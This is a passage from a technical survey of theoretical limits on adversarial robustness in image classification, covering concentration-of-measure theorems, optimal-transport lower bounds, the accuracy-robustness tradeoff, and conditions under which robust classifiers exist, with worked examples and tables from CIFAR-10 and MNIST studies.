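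A classifier's territories, on the other hand, must fill the cube, because it assigns a label to every point. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared natural classes with these territories on CIFAR-10. By one measure of dimension, the natural pictures in a class vary in about 10 directions, while the inputs that an ordinary network assigns to the class with over 90% confidence vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072. A second measure gave about 20 for the pictures and at least 500 for the inputs. They found these inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident, so the high figures partly reflect the noise. Still, across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional territories were more robust. If this explanation is right, the networks are vulnerable because they assign far more of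 the cube to the classes than the classes need. A better classifier could assign less if it had another option for the rest of the cube, such as answering "don't know".

### Why small changes to every pixel are harder to cover

The cube theorem is weak for the ℓ∞ budgets that most experiments use. Its formula still holds for ℓ∞, because a change of ℓ2 length r alters no coordinate by more than r. But an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole picture. At the usual budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1.

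Shafahi and colleagues still get a guarantee from a sharper version of the bound, which replaces exp(−πr²)/(2πr) with an exact Gaussian tail and accounts for how little of the cube the classifier assigns to a class. If a class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube and the classifier assigns it exactly that fraction, an attack with a budget of 8/255 is guaranteed to succeed on about 23% of its members. This guarantee is well short of an impossibility result, and it does not improve as n grows.

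A simple classifier shows that no proof could give a much stronger guarantee for the cube. Suppose one class is the half of the cube in which the first pixel value is below ½, and the classifier uses only that value. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 succeeds only on members whose first value lies within 8/255 of the threshold, which is 6.3% of the class. The sharper bound also guarantees 6.3%, so no theorem could guarantee more for a class of this size. Changing the other pixels doesn't help the attacker against this classifier, whereas a typical network adds up evidence from all of them.

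### Bigger pictures

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether higher resolution makes pictures harder to defend, as one might expect if ℓ2 distances in the cube grow with n and the necessary budget does not. They took MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and defined "big MNIST" by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. They proved that every classifier of MNIST has adversarial examples within r for at least a share p of a class if and only if every classifier of big MNIST has them within br for at least the same share.

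Two constructions prove it:

- Given a classifier for big pictures, we can use it on small ones by enlarging them first. A change of length r to the small picture becomes a change of length br to the big one, so whatever fools the combined classifier fools the big one at br.
- Given a classifier for small pictures, we can use it on big ones by averaging each block. A change of length br to the big picture becomes a change of length at most r, so the combined classifier is no easier to fool than the small one.

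Enlarging a picture also multiplies its length by b, so the limit stays the same relative to that length. The extra dimensions don't help the attacker because the data don't spread into them.

Real networks matched this only after adversarial training. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the images grew. With adversarial training, the curve of errors against budget became twice as wide when the images went from 28 to 56 pixels per side, and doubled in width again at 112. It also had the sudden drop that the cube theorem predicts, and Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these classifiers operate close to the fundamental limit. With or without adversarial training, CIFAR-10 classifiers (3,072 dimensions) were far easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions). They suggest that photographs vary in more complicated ways than digits, which lowers U and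 with it the attainable robustness.

That comparison fits the theory, but it cannot show whether the limit is lower or the training was poorer. RobustBench scores on the same images have risen a lot since then, though under an ℓ∞ budget, so it would be rash to treat the 2018 curves as a limit.

The averaging construction also applies to ordinary photographs. Someone with a good classifier for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels could shrink larger pictures to that size and lose no robustness per pixel, although the accuracy would be that of the small classifier. Trained networks do much worse. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues raised the resolution from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 and measured the mean squared change needed to fool a model on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. For the most robust of 16 models, this change fell about sixfold on photographs of food and more than twentyfold when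 the task was to identify which AI image generator made a picture. They leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible, but a limit on all classifiers cannot be the explanation, because averaging would avoid the loss.

Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed". They argue that every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but that the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the choice of distance, and that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images. They add that for complex images the limits may be far worse than people would intuitively expect.

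### Images from a smooth generator

One response to the density problem is to model only the images that occur instead of the whole cube. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator g, a function that turns a list z of d independent, normally distributed numbers into an image. Neural networks that create images often work this way, and d can be much smaller than the number of pixels. The theorem holds even if these images occupy no volume in the cube.

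The generator has to be smooth. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt, where the constant L is called the Lipschitz constant. Now sort the lists z according to the label that the classifier gives to g(z). If no label has probability above one half, then for each label, the lists with other labels make up at least half of the Gaussian space. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality puts most lists close to a different label, and smoothness carries this over to the pictures. At budget r, the share of pictures whose label the attacker can change is at least

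1 − √(π/2)·exp(−r²/(2L²)).

At r = 2L this is 83%. Suppose we scale the pictures so that their average length matches that of their lists, which is about √d. With L = 1, the attacker's change of 2L is about a fifth of a picture's length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. With more classes, a smaller change is enough. For half of the pictures, the attacker needs a change of at most 0.67L with two equally likely classes and 0.36L with ten.

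This theorem is about changed predictions, so it too covers perfect classifiers. The altered picture must be an output of the generator, which Fawzi and colleagues call the in-distribution case. In the more familiar unconstrained case, the attacker may produce any picture, so the change needed is never larger. But the two limits differ by at most a factor of two, because a defender can replace each incoming picture with the nearest one that the generator can produce, and classify that. If the attacker moves a picture by r, the replacement lies within r of the altered picture and hence within 2r of the original. An unconstrained attacker must therefore move the picture at least half as far as an in-distribution attacker to change the label.

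Fawzi and colleagues also prove a result on transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the pictures, a single change alters both predictions with nearly the same guarantee, less 2δ. (The guarantee needs each class to be slightly rarer than one half, and the two new labels may differ.)

To get numerical values, they trained generators with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, and estimated how smooth the generators were. The table gives the size of change that is enough to alter the classifier's label for a quarter of the pictures, as a percentage of the average picture's length.

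| Pictures and network | Theoretical limit | Measured, in-distribution | Measured, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The limits still allow considerable robustness. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 27.7, so 10% of that is about 2.8, compared with 1.74 for shifting every value by 8/255. Even at a distance of 2.8, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples for only a quarter of the pictures. The adversarially trained network fell short of the limit by a factor of 50 in the unconstrained case, so engineers of the time had a lot of room for improvement.

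Fawzi and colleagues also apply their result to human vision. If natural images came from a smooth generator with very large d, small changes would fool every classifier, including people. The researchers reasonably conclude that anyone who believes people are robust must reject such a model of natural images.

There is also a more direct reason for doubt, which is that a Gaussian distribution is a single connected cloud, and a smooth function cannot split it into well-separated classes. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions? (2022)* proves that the less probability lies between two clusters of data, the larger the generator's Lipschitz constant L must be. When L is large, the robustness bound permits large distances to the nearest change of label. The bound is therefore weaker when classes are far apart than when pictures can shade gradually from one class into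 another.

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) removes this restriction by giving each class its own generator, so pictures of cats need not blend into pictures of dogs. But without a shared cloud, there is no boundary between classes for the isoperimetric argument to use, and the proof must again start from an existing error region. If the classifier errs on at least 5% of each class and the budget equals L, accuracy under attack cannot exceed about 74%. The argument gives no limit for a classifier with no errors. On generated versions of MNIST and ImageNet pictures, Zhang and colleagues also found a large gap between their limits and the robustness of the best models they tested.

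### Dohmatob's transport condition

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a single condition behind these results. He calls his main result a strong "no free lunch" theorem, following an earlier one by Tsipras and colleagues for a particular artificial task. Like the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, it assumes the classifier makes some errors on the class being considered, so it combines the spread of that class with an error region inside it.

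The condition compares two ways of measuring how far another distribution Q is from the distribution P of the class. The transport distance W(Q, P) is the root-mean-square distance that probability must travel, under the cheapest plan, to turn one into the other. The relative entropy KL(Q‖P) measures how strongly Q departs from P in its probabilities, regardless of distance. P satisfies the transport inequality with constant σ if, for every Q,

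W(Q, P) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(Q‖P)).

In other words, a moderate reweighting of the class never requires moving probability very far. A class made of two widely separated clusters violates this for any small σ, because shifting even a little weight between them means moving it across the gap.

The bound follows in a few steps. Let B be the part of the class that the classifier gets wrong, with probability η, and let S be the part farther than r from B, with probability s. Restricting P to B gives a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/η), so its transport distance from P is at most σ√(2 ln(1/η)). The same holds for S with s in place of η. Moving everything from B to S by way of P therefore costs at most the sum of the two, but every bit of probability has to travel at least r. Hence

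r ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/η)) + σ√(2 ln(1/s)).

Solving for s shows that once r exceeds r* = σ√(2 ln(1/η)), accuracy under attack on that class is at most exp(−(r − r*)²/(2σ²)). For η = 1%, r* is 3.03σ, and accuracy is at most 1% at twice that distance, 6.07σ. The exact Gaussian inequality gives the same 1% limit at 4.65σ, so the general bound is only modestly looser.

Many distributions satisfy the condition. For a Gaussian class, σ is the standard deviation in its widest direction. For a sphere of radius R in n dimensions, σ is about R/√n, which recovers the earlier result for concentric spheres up to a constant. If a generator with Lipschitz constant L produces the class from standard Gaussian vectors, σ is at most L. Dohmatob describes σ as the natural noise level of the problem and concludes that changes slightly larger than σ can fool any imperfect classifier.

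For photographs, the widest direction could make this noise level rather high. Suppose the average brightness of pictures in a class has a standard deviation of 0.1. The class then has a standard deviation of 5.5 along the direction that changes all 3,072 values equally, so σ must be at least 5.5. With a 1% error rate, r* is already about 17, not much less than the distance between two random points in the cube.

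Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version, in which the necessary budget shrinks with the square root of the dimension. This version is false in general, for the same reason that the cube bound is weak, though the ℓ2 theorem is unaffected. Suppose the data is standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions and a classifier errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The ℓ∞ version would give an accuracy of at most 1% at a budget of 0.06, but the true accuracy is almost 99%.

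A convolutional network with 98% accuracy on MNIST lost accuracy slowly and then suddenly as the ℓ∞ budget rose. Dohmatob takes this as a hint that the theory may extend to real data, but one network's curve is weak evidence about all networks. He closes by suggesting that, if the limits are as broad as they seem, researchers should reconsider what they allow the attacker to do, much as engineers can raise the capacity of a communication channel by changing its constraints. This suggestion depends less on the MNIST experiment.

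## Classes that lie within the attacker's reach of each other

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are so alike that an attacker can turn both into the same third picture. Whatever label a classifier gives the third picture, it is wrong about one of the originals. If many cats and dogs form such pairs, every classifier has a high robust error, even one that makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. This argument doesn't depend on high dimension or concentration of measure. For two classes, it leads to an exact formula for the lowest possible robust error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the formula for any data distribution, and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof.

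### The cost of pairing cats with dogs

Let the two classes be equally likely. Pair off all the cats with all the dogs, so that each bit of probability is used exactly once, and charge 1 for a pair more than 2r apart and 0 for any other pair. The optimal transport cost C is the lowest average charge that any pairing can achieve. Two pictures at most 2r apart can both reach the point halfway between them with a budget of r, so C is the share of pairs that the attacker cannot merge. The formula is

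least robust error = (1 − C)/2.

The proof has two halves, one for the attacker and one for the classifier.

1. Take the cheapest pairing. If a pair costs 0, a classifier can withstand the attack on at most one of its two members. If it costs 1, the classifier may withstand both.
2. The accuracy under attack on cats plus the accuracy under attack on dogs is therefore at most 1 + C. The average of the two is at most (1 + C)/2, which puts the robust error at (1 − C)/2 or more.
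3. To find a classifier that does this well, use a theorem of Strassen's: C is also the largest value, over all sets S, of the probability that a cat lies in S minus the probability that a dog lies in the 2r-expansion of S. Choose the best S, and label everything within r of it "cat" and everything else "dog".
4. Cats in S are safe, because the attacker cannot take them farther than r from S. Dogs outside the 2r-expansion are safe too, because the attacker cannot bring them within r of S. The two accuracies add up to 1 + C, so the classifier attains the bound.

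When r = 0, only identical pictures can be paired without adding to C. C is then the total variation distance between the classes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two classes assign to the same set. The lowest error possible without an attacker, called the Bayes error, is (1 − C)/2. When the attacker can merge every pair, the lowest possible robust error is 50%, so no classifier does better than random guessing.

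The limit can be positive even when the Bayes error is zero. Let one class be uniform between 0 and 1 and the other uniform between 1.2 and 2.2. Any threshold in the gap separates them perfectly, but with r = 0.2 the attacker can merge the top fifth of the lower class with the bottom fifth of the upper class. C is then 0.8, and no classifier has a robust error below 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues stress that this differs from the concentration theorems of Mahloujifar and Dohmatob, which start from a classifier's existing errors and apply only once the budget passes a threshold.

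The formula uses the corrupted-instance definition, so a high value of (1 − C)/2 may mean only that the attacker is allowed to change an image of a cat into an image of a dog. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore propose the formula for judging whether a budget is large or small for a given task.

### Two Gaussian classes

Let one class be normally distributed around −2 and the other around +2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with budget r can shift every input in each class by r towards the other class, which moves the means to −(2 − r) and 2 − r. Telling the shifted classes apart is an ordinary classification problem with a Bayes error of Φ(r − 2), so no classifier can do better against this attack. A threshold at 0 achieves this error, since the attacker can never move an input more than r towards it.

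| Budget r | Transport cost C | Least robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.954 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 0.683 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.383 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |

The best classifier changes abruptly when r passes 2. At r = 3, the threshold at 0 is wrong 84% of the time under attack, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is better.

If both classes have the same spread in every direction and the budget is in ℓ2, only the distance between the two means matters, so means 4 apart give the table above in any number of dimensions. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the same 15.9% at r = 1 for a classifier that errs on 2.3% of each class. In the earlier examples a defender could in principle escape by making fewer errors, but here no classifier can get below 2.3% error, even without an attack, because the classes overlap.

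### Matching pictures in a dataset

C can be computed exactly for a finite set of pictures. With k pictures in each class, measure the distance between every cat and every dog, and connect those at most 2r apart. Then find M, the largest number of connected pairs that share no picture. The lowest possible robust error on this dataset is M/(2k). For example, if k is 2,000 and M is 200, it is 5%. Counting all the close pairs would overstate the difficulty, because one cat that is close to fifty dogs adds fifty pairs but may cause only one error.

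Bhagoji and colleagues did this calculation for classes 3 and 7 of the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), using 2,000 training pictures from each class. They also trained networks adversarially on the same two-class tasks.

| Pictures | ℓ∞ budget at which the limit leaves 0 | ℓ∞ budgets at which robust training worked | ℓ2 budget beyond which robust training failed |
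|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | up to 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | up to 0.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | just above 0.2 | up to 0.1 | 1.5 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, so for the two greyscale datasets the limit appears only at budgets that make the task meaningless. For CIFAR-10 it appears at more than six times the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). The 0.1 for CIFAR-10 is the largest budget at which other researchers had shown robust classification by 2019. Pydi and Jog compared the cat and dog classes of CIFAR-10 (classes 3 and 5) and found that the limit was still 0 at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255 and at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Overlap between the pictures in these datasets therefore does not explain the networks' failures at small budgets.

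### Why a zero can mislead

A limit of zero on a dataset guarantees that some classifier labels all of its pictures correctly even under attack, but that classifier may have memorised them. The result is much weaker evidence about new pictures. Any fixed classifier has, on average, the same robust error on a random sample as on the whole distribution, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. The matching calculation therefore tends to underestimate the true limit.

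In high dimensions, the matching calculation can miss the limit altogether. Suppose two classes have the same standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions. No classifier can do better than 50% accuracy, even without an attacker. But two random points are about 78 apart, and among 2,000 samples from each class the closest pair is almost certainly more than 70 apart, so the calculation would give a minimum robust error of zero for every ℓ2 budget up to 35.

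Pydi and Jog tried to get a more informative number by surrounding each picture with Gaussian noise, as engineers sometimes do in training. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, this raised the limit from 0 to 25%. However, they set the noise's standard deviation to half the average distance between pictures of the two classes. By their formula, a limit of 25% implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 for brightness values that range from 0 to 1. That much noise would make the pictures unrecognisable, and the same formula gives a limit of about 16% even without an attack.

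A larger sample helps only slowly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) takes a classifier that is optimal for a sample of m examples and bounds its excess loss under attack on the whole distribution. The bound shrinks like m to the power −1/n in n dimensions, or −1/k if the data effectively vary in fewer than k directions. With k = 20, halving the bound takes about a million times as many examples.

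Their result also requires the attacker's penalty to rise smoothly with distance, because a hard limit on distance makes the lowest possible robust error jump when inputs move slightly. In their example, three equally likely inputs from three classes are just close enough for the attacker to move them all to a common point, and the lowest possible robust error is 2/3. If one input moves away by any amount, the attacker can merge only the other two, and the error drops to 1/3.

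For photographs, the robustness of human vision is better evidence than the matching calculation, because if the attacker could turn a cat and a dog into the same picture, people could not tell them apart.

### Ten classes instead of two

With more than two classes, the least robust error depends on more than which pairs of inputs the attacker can merge. Suppose three equally likely inputs, one from each class, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. When r is below 1, the attacker can't merge any of them. Between 1 and about 1.15, it can merge any two but not all three. The classifier then does best by picking one of a merged input's two possible classes at random, which gives a robust error of 1/2. Above about 1.15, the attacker can move all three to the centre of the triangle, and the least robust error rises to 2/3.

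In the middle range, a classifier that randomizes its answers can do better than one with fixed answers. With fixed answers, it can protect only one of the three inputs, because it must give that input's label to both midpoints the attacker can move it to, and each of the other inputs needs one of those midpoints. The robust error with fixed answers is therefore already 2/3 at r = 1. With two classes, randomizing gives no advantage.

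Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) generalised this reasoning in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*. Let q(v) be the probability that the classifier labels example v correctly under attack. Whenever the attacker can move examples from different classes to the same point, their q values can sum to at most 1. Maximising the average q under these constraints is a linear program, and its solution gives the exact limit and a classifier that attains it. (Their discussion of the three-input case gives accuracies where it should give error rates.) In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) approached the many-class problem by extending optimal transport from pairs to groups with one member from each class.

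The exact program is usually too large to solve. Ten classes with 5,000 pictures each give about 10³⁷ groups to check. Dai and colleagues therefore kept only the constraints on small groups, such as pairs and triples. Dropping constraints cannot raise the computed error, so the result is still a valid lower limit. The reduced program corresponds to a game in which the classifier receives a short list of classes that includes the right one. They also computed an upper limit on the least error, and the two limits were close at the budgets researchers use in practice. Combining only the two-class limits was far less accurate. Adversarially trained networks fell much further short of the optimum with many classes than with two.

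One possible reason for the shortfall is that networks are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy rather than the error rate. Cross-entropy is −ln q when the network gives the correct class a probability of q. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) computed the least cross-entropy under attack for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, using the same constraints on q as for the least error rate. Trained networks came fairly close to this optimum but remained much further from the least error rate. The choice of loss therefore explains part of the shortfall, but not all of it, because the networks did not fully reach the cross-entropy optimum either.

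*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the method to many classes and a wide range of losses. The lower limit on the error rate is also a valid lower limit on cross-entropy, because 1 − q never exceeds −ln q, where q is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. However, this limit can be loose. If the attacker can merge four equally common classes completely, the least error is 0.75 and the least cross-entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. The method was tested on 50 pictures each of the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and limiting the constraints to groups of two or three classes made little difference at small budgets. With so few pictures, the test shows that the calculation is workable but is little evidence about MNIST as a whole.

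### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Adversarially trained networks have usually been less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that this conflict between robustness and accuracy may be inherent, and proved that it is for a simple distribution. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Every other feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of s times the label, where s is small. Each of these normal features is nearly useless alone, but together they can identify the label almost perfectly.

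With p = 0.95, s = 0.03 and 10,000 weak features, a classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the first has an ordinary error of 0.13%. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because 0.06 is too little to change a 1 into a −1.

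No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the attack, a positive input with a correct first feature looks exactly like an unaltered negative input with a misleading one. Inputs of the first kind make up 95% of the positive class, and their natural lookalikes make up 5% of the negative class. If the classifier labels the lookalikes correctly, it must get the attacked inputs wrong. Every percentage point of ordinary error can therefore buy at most 19 points of accuracy under attack, and in general

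accuracy under attack ≤ η·p/(1 − p).

A classifier with an ordinary error of 1% has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

The conflict depends on the classes overlapping within the attacker's reach. In this example, the transport formula gives a lowest possible robust error of 5%, while the lowest possible ordinary error is below 0.13%, so different classifiers must achieve these two minimums. If the attacker could not merge any pairs, C would be 1, and the best robust classifier would make no errors with or without an attack.

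Overlap does not always create a conflict between accuracy and robustness, however. In the Gaussian example, the threshold at 0 is both the most accurate classifier and the most robust one for every budget up to 2. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, whether a conflict arises depends on how the attacker's distance fits the data. When the data has equal spread in every direction, an ℓ2 attacker weakens all the useful features by the same proportion. An ℓ∞ attacker can erase every feature whose mean is smaller than the budget, so the best classifier has to stop relying on those features as the budget grows.

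In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues disputed the claim that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each picture and the nearest picture of a different class in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. In all four, even the closest pictures from different classes were more than twice the attacker's usual budget, r, apart. If whole classes are separated like this, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because an attacker who moves a picture of a cat by up to r leaves it within r of a cat and more than r from every dog. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which either let the network's output change too sharply near the data or generalise poorly to new pictures.

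Their argument removes the reason for thinking that the example of Tsipras and colleagues describes photographs. But the measurements alone do not prove that whole classes are separated, because samples from the two identical Gaussian distributions above would also look well separated. The nearest-member rule also needs every possible cat and dog, and it classifies new photographs poorly when it has only the training pictures to compare them with. Later training results favour Yang and colleagues. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the best robust model for CIFAR-10 is now only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the model with ordinary training, although the robust model had far more training data.

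## Why data confined to small regions can be classified robustly

The theorems about spheres, cubes and smooth generators apply only to data that is spread out. Photographs don't seem to be spread out, and some researchers argue that adversarial examples are avoidable for such data. Their argument usually starts from human vision.

### Human vision as a robust classifier

Bubeck and colleagues cited human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist. If people label nearly all photographs correctly after any change within the budget r, any theorem that rules out robust classifiers at that budget must assume something untrue of photographs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) start from this conflict in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, and add that people are robust without being perfectly accurate. Someone may misread a badly written 5 as a 6, but small changes to ordinary digits cause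 no confusion, so the misread digits must be far from most other digits.

The weak point is the phrase "any change within the budget". Attackers fool networks by following the gradient, and nobody can compute the gradient of a human observer. We know only that the changes that fool networks rarely fool people, which is a weaker claim, and people may have adversarial examples of their own. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which images optimised on adversarially trained networks also affected human judgements. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines changes within the usual budget for small photographs, at most 8/255, that fooled a classifier, and reports that they "not infrequently" changed what people saw too.

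A network can also be robust without classifying images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each of which made two robust ImageNet classifiers choose different classes, and asked 60 people to pick between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers involved matched people's choices about half the time, but their average had to be close to half because exactly one classifier in each pair can agree with the person. A more informative comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers, which matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. Low robust error doesn't rule out this disagreement, because it restricts a classifier only within r of the data, and these images were not small alterations of photographs.

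### What robustness requires of the data

Pal and colleagues asked what the existence of a robust classifier implies about the data. They assume inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, measure the budget in ℓ2, and use the corrupted-instance definition. They call a class "concentrated" if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of its probability and has volume at most C·exp(−nr), for a constant C. "Packed" is a less confusing word for this property, which is different from concentration of measure.

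Their first theorem is that if any classifier has robust error of at most δ, then at least one class is packed, with C equal to the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. If there are K equally common classes, all of them are packed, with Kδ in place of δ and the largest assigned volume as C. The proof peels a layer off the classifier's region:

1. Robust error is an average over the classes, so it is at most δ for at least one of them. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class.
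2. A member withstands the attack only if everything within r of it lies in A. Let S be the set of all such points, which is A without its outer layer of thickness r. S contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Adding a ball of radius r to every point of S gives a set that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the nth root of this set's volume is at least the nth root of S's volume plus the nth root of the ball's.
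4. A fits inside a ball of radius 1, so the nth root of the small ball's volume is at least r times that of A's. The volume of S is therefore at most (1 − r)ⁿ times the volume of A, which is less than exp(−nr) times it.

With n = 3,072 and r = 0.1, S has less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of A's volume. Almost any high-dimensional data meet this condition. The proof assumes that the data stay at least 0.1 away from the edge of the ball, which alone confines them to a ball of radius 0.9 with the same share of the volume. If the classifier assigns each of ten classes a tenth of the ball, the theorem improves on this assumption by only a factor of ten.

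Packing isn't sufficient either. Pal and colleagues note that all the classes could be packed into the same set. Even classes that don't overlap can be impossible to classify robustly. If the ball of radius 0.9 is cut in half and each class gets one half, both classes are packed, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly every point is within 0.1 of the cut. The attacker can move nearly every input and its mirror image in the other class to the same point, so no classifier does much better than guessing.

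### Enough space between the classes

The second theorem adds the missing condition, which is separation between the classes. Suppose each class has a set S that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2r of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier assigns a point to a class if the point is within r of that class's set and no other. If an input starts in its own class's set and more than 2r from the others, an attack of size r leaves it within r of its own set and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

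This generalises the nearest-member rule of Yang and colleagues by allowing a few exceptions. The proof doesn't use volume, though small sets do leave more space between classes. In general, the required gap cannot be reduced from 2r to r, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might achieve this. If each class is a single picture and the two pictures are 1.5r apart, the attacker can turn both into the picture halfway between them.

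The classes may even cross. In one of the paper's examples, every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, points in the first class have a first coordinate close to 0, and points in the second class have a second coordinate close to 0. The attacker can succeed only near where the classes cross, so robust error is at most about 2r, or 10% for r = 0.05.

In another example, one class lies within an angle of 0.1 of the north pole, and the other covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class grows denser without limit towards the pole, so the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no bound for it. Pal and colleagues put the classifier's boundary at the edge of this class, which leaves half of its members within 0.05 of an error. A boundary at an angle of 0.8 is much more robust. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, at an angle of about 1.57,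 so even an attacker with a budget of 0.7 can cause errors on fewer than one input in 10,000. In the earlier example, where ten classes share the sphere evenly, a budget of 0.07 was enough for the attacker.

### Two uses of the word "concentration"

In the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, concentration is bad for the defender because it puts almost every input near an error. Pal and colleagues use the same word for a different property, one that data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They describe it as concentration relative to the uniform distribution, which assigns probability in proportion to volume. Data can have both properties or neither.

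| Data | Concentration of measure | Packed into a tiny share of the volume | Robust classifier exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional cube, cut into two halves | yes | no | no |
| The two half-balls above | yes | yes | no |
| Two small clusters, far apart | no | yes | yes |
| One number between 0 and 1, cut at ½ | no | no | yes, except near the cut |

In these examples, robustness depends on the first property, not the second. A lack of concentration of measure doesn't guarantee robustness, though, because the classes could still overlap. Measurements are needed to determine whether photographs have concentration of measure at realistic perturbation budgets.

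### A classifier for data near flat subspaces

Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for data in which each class lies near a low-dimensional flat subspace through the origin. Computer-vision researchers have used this model for faces under varying light. A picture from a class is then roughly a weighted sum of a few training pictures from the same class, and the classifier looks for those pictures:

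1. For every training picture s, draw two parallel walls that bound the points d with −1 ≤ s·d ≤ 1. Together, the walls enclose a polyhedron.
2. Multiply the input by a fixed constant and find the nearest point of the polyhedron.
3. That point lies on one or more walls. Output the most common label among the training pictures that those walls belong to.

The guarantee comes from the second step. For any point directly above a table top, however high, the nearest part of the table is the top. Similarly, all inputs above the same face of the polyhedron get the same label, so some very large changes to an input don't change its label, though a short step sideways may.

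On MNIST digits scaled to length 1, the new classifier was about 97% accurate. Pal and colleagues compared it with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and guarantees that the result stays the same within some ℓ2 radius. They attacked a smoothed network using only changes covered by the new classifier's guarantee. With an attack budget of about 0.4, the network's accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, while the new classifier lost no accuracy.

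The new classifier could not have lost this test. An ordinary attacker, however, can leave the guaranteed region, and a separate search did find successful attacks. Smoothing's own guarantees covered fewer than 10% of the digits beyond a radius of about 0.06, but they used only 100 noisy copies per digit, which limits the radius to 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied their method to features computed by another network and did not determine whether an attacker could corrupt those features. The experiments therefore show that the structure of data can provide useful guarantees for digits, but they provide little evidence about photographs.

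### The regions that networks assign to a class

Pal and colleagues recommend classifiers designed for small regions of the input space. Ordinary networks appear to do something very different. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the set of inputs a network classifies confidently on CIFAR-10 has a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, while the set of natural pictures has a dimension of 10 to 20. To find the confident inputs, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%, collecting up to a million samples per class.

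The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

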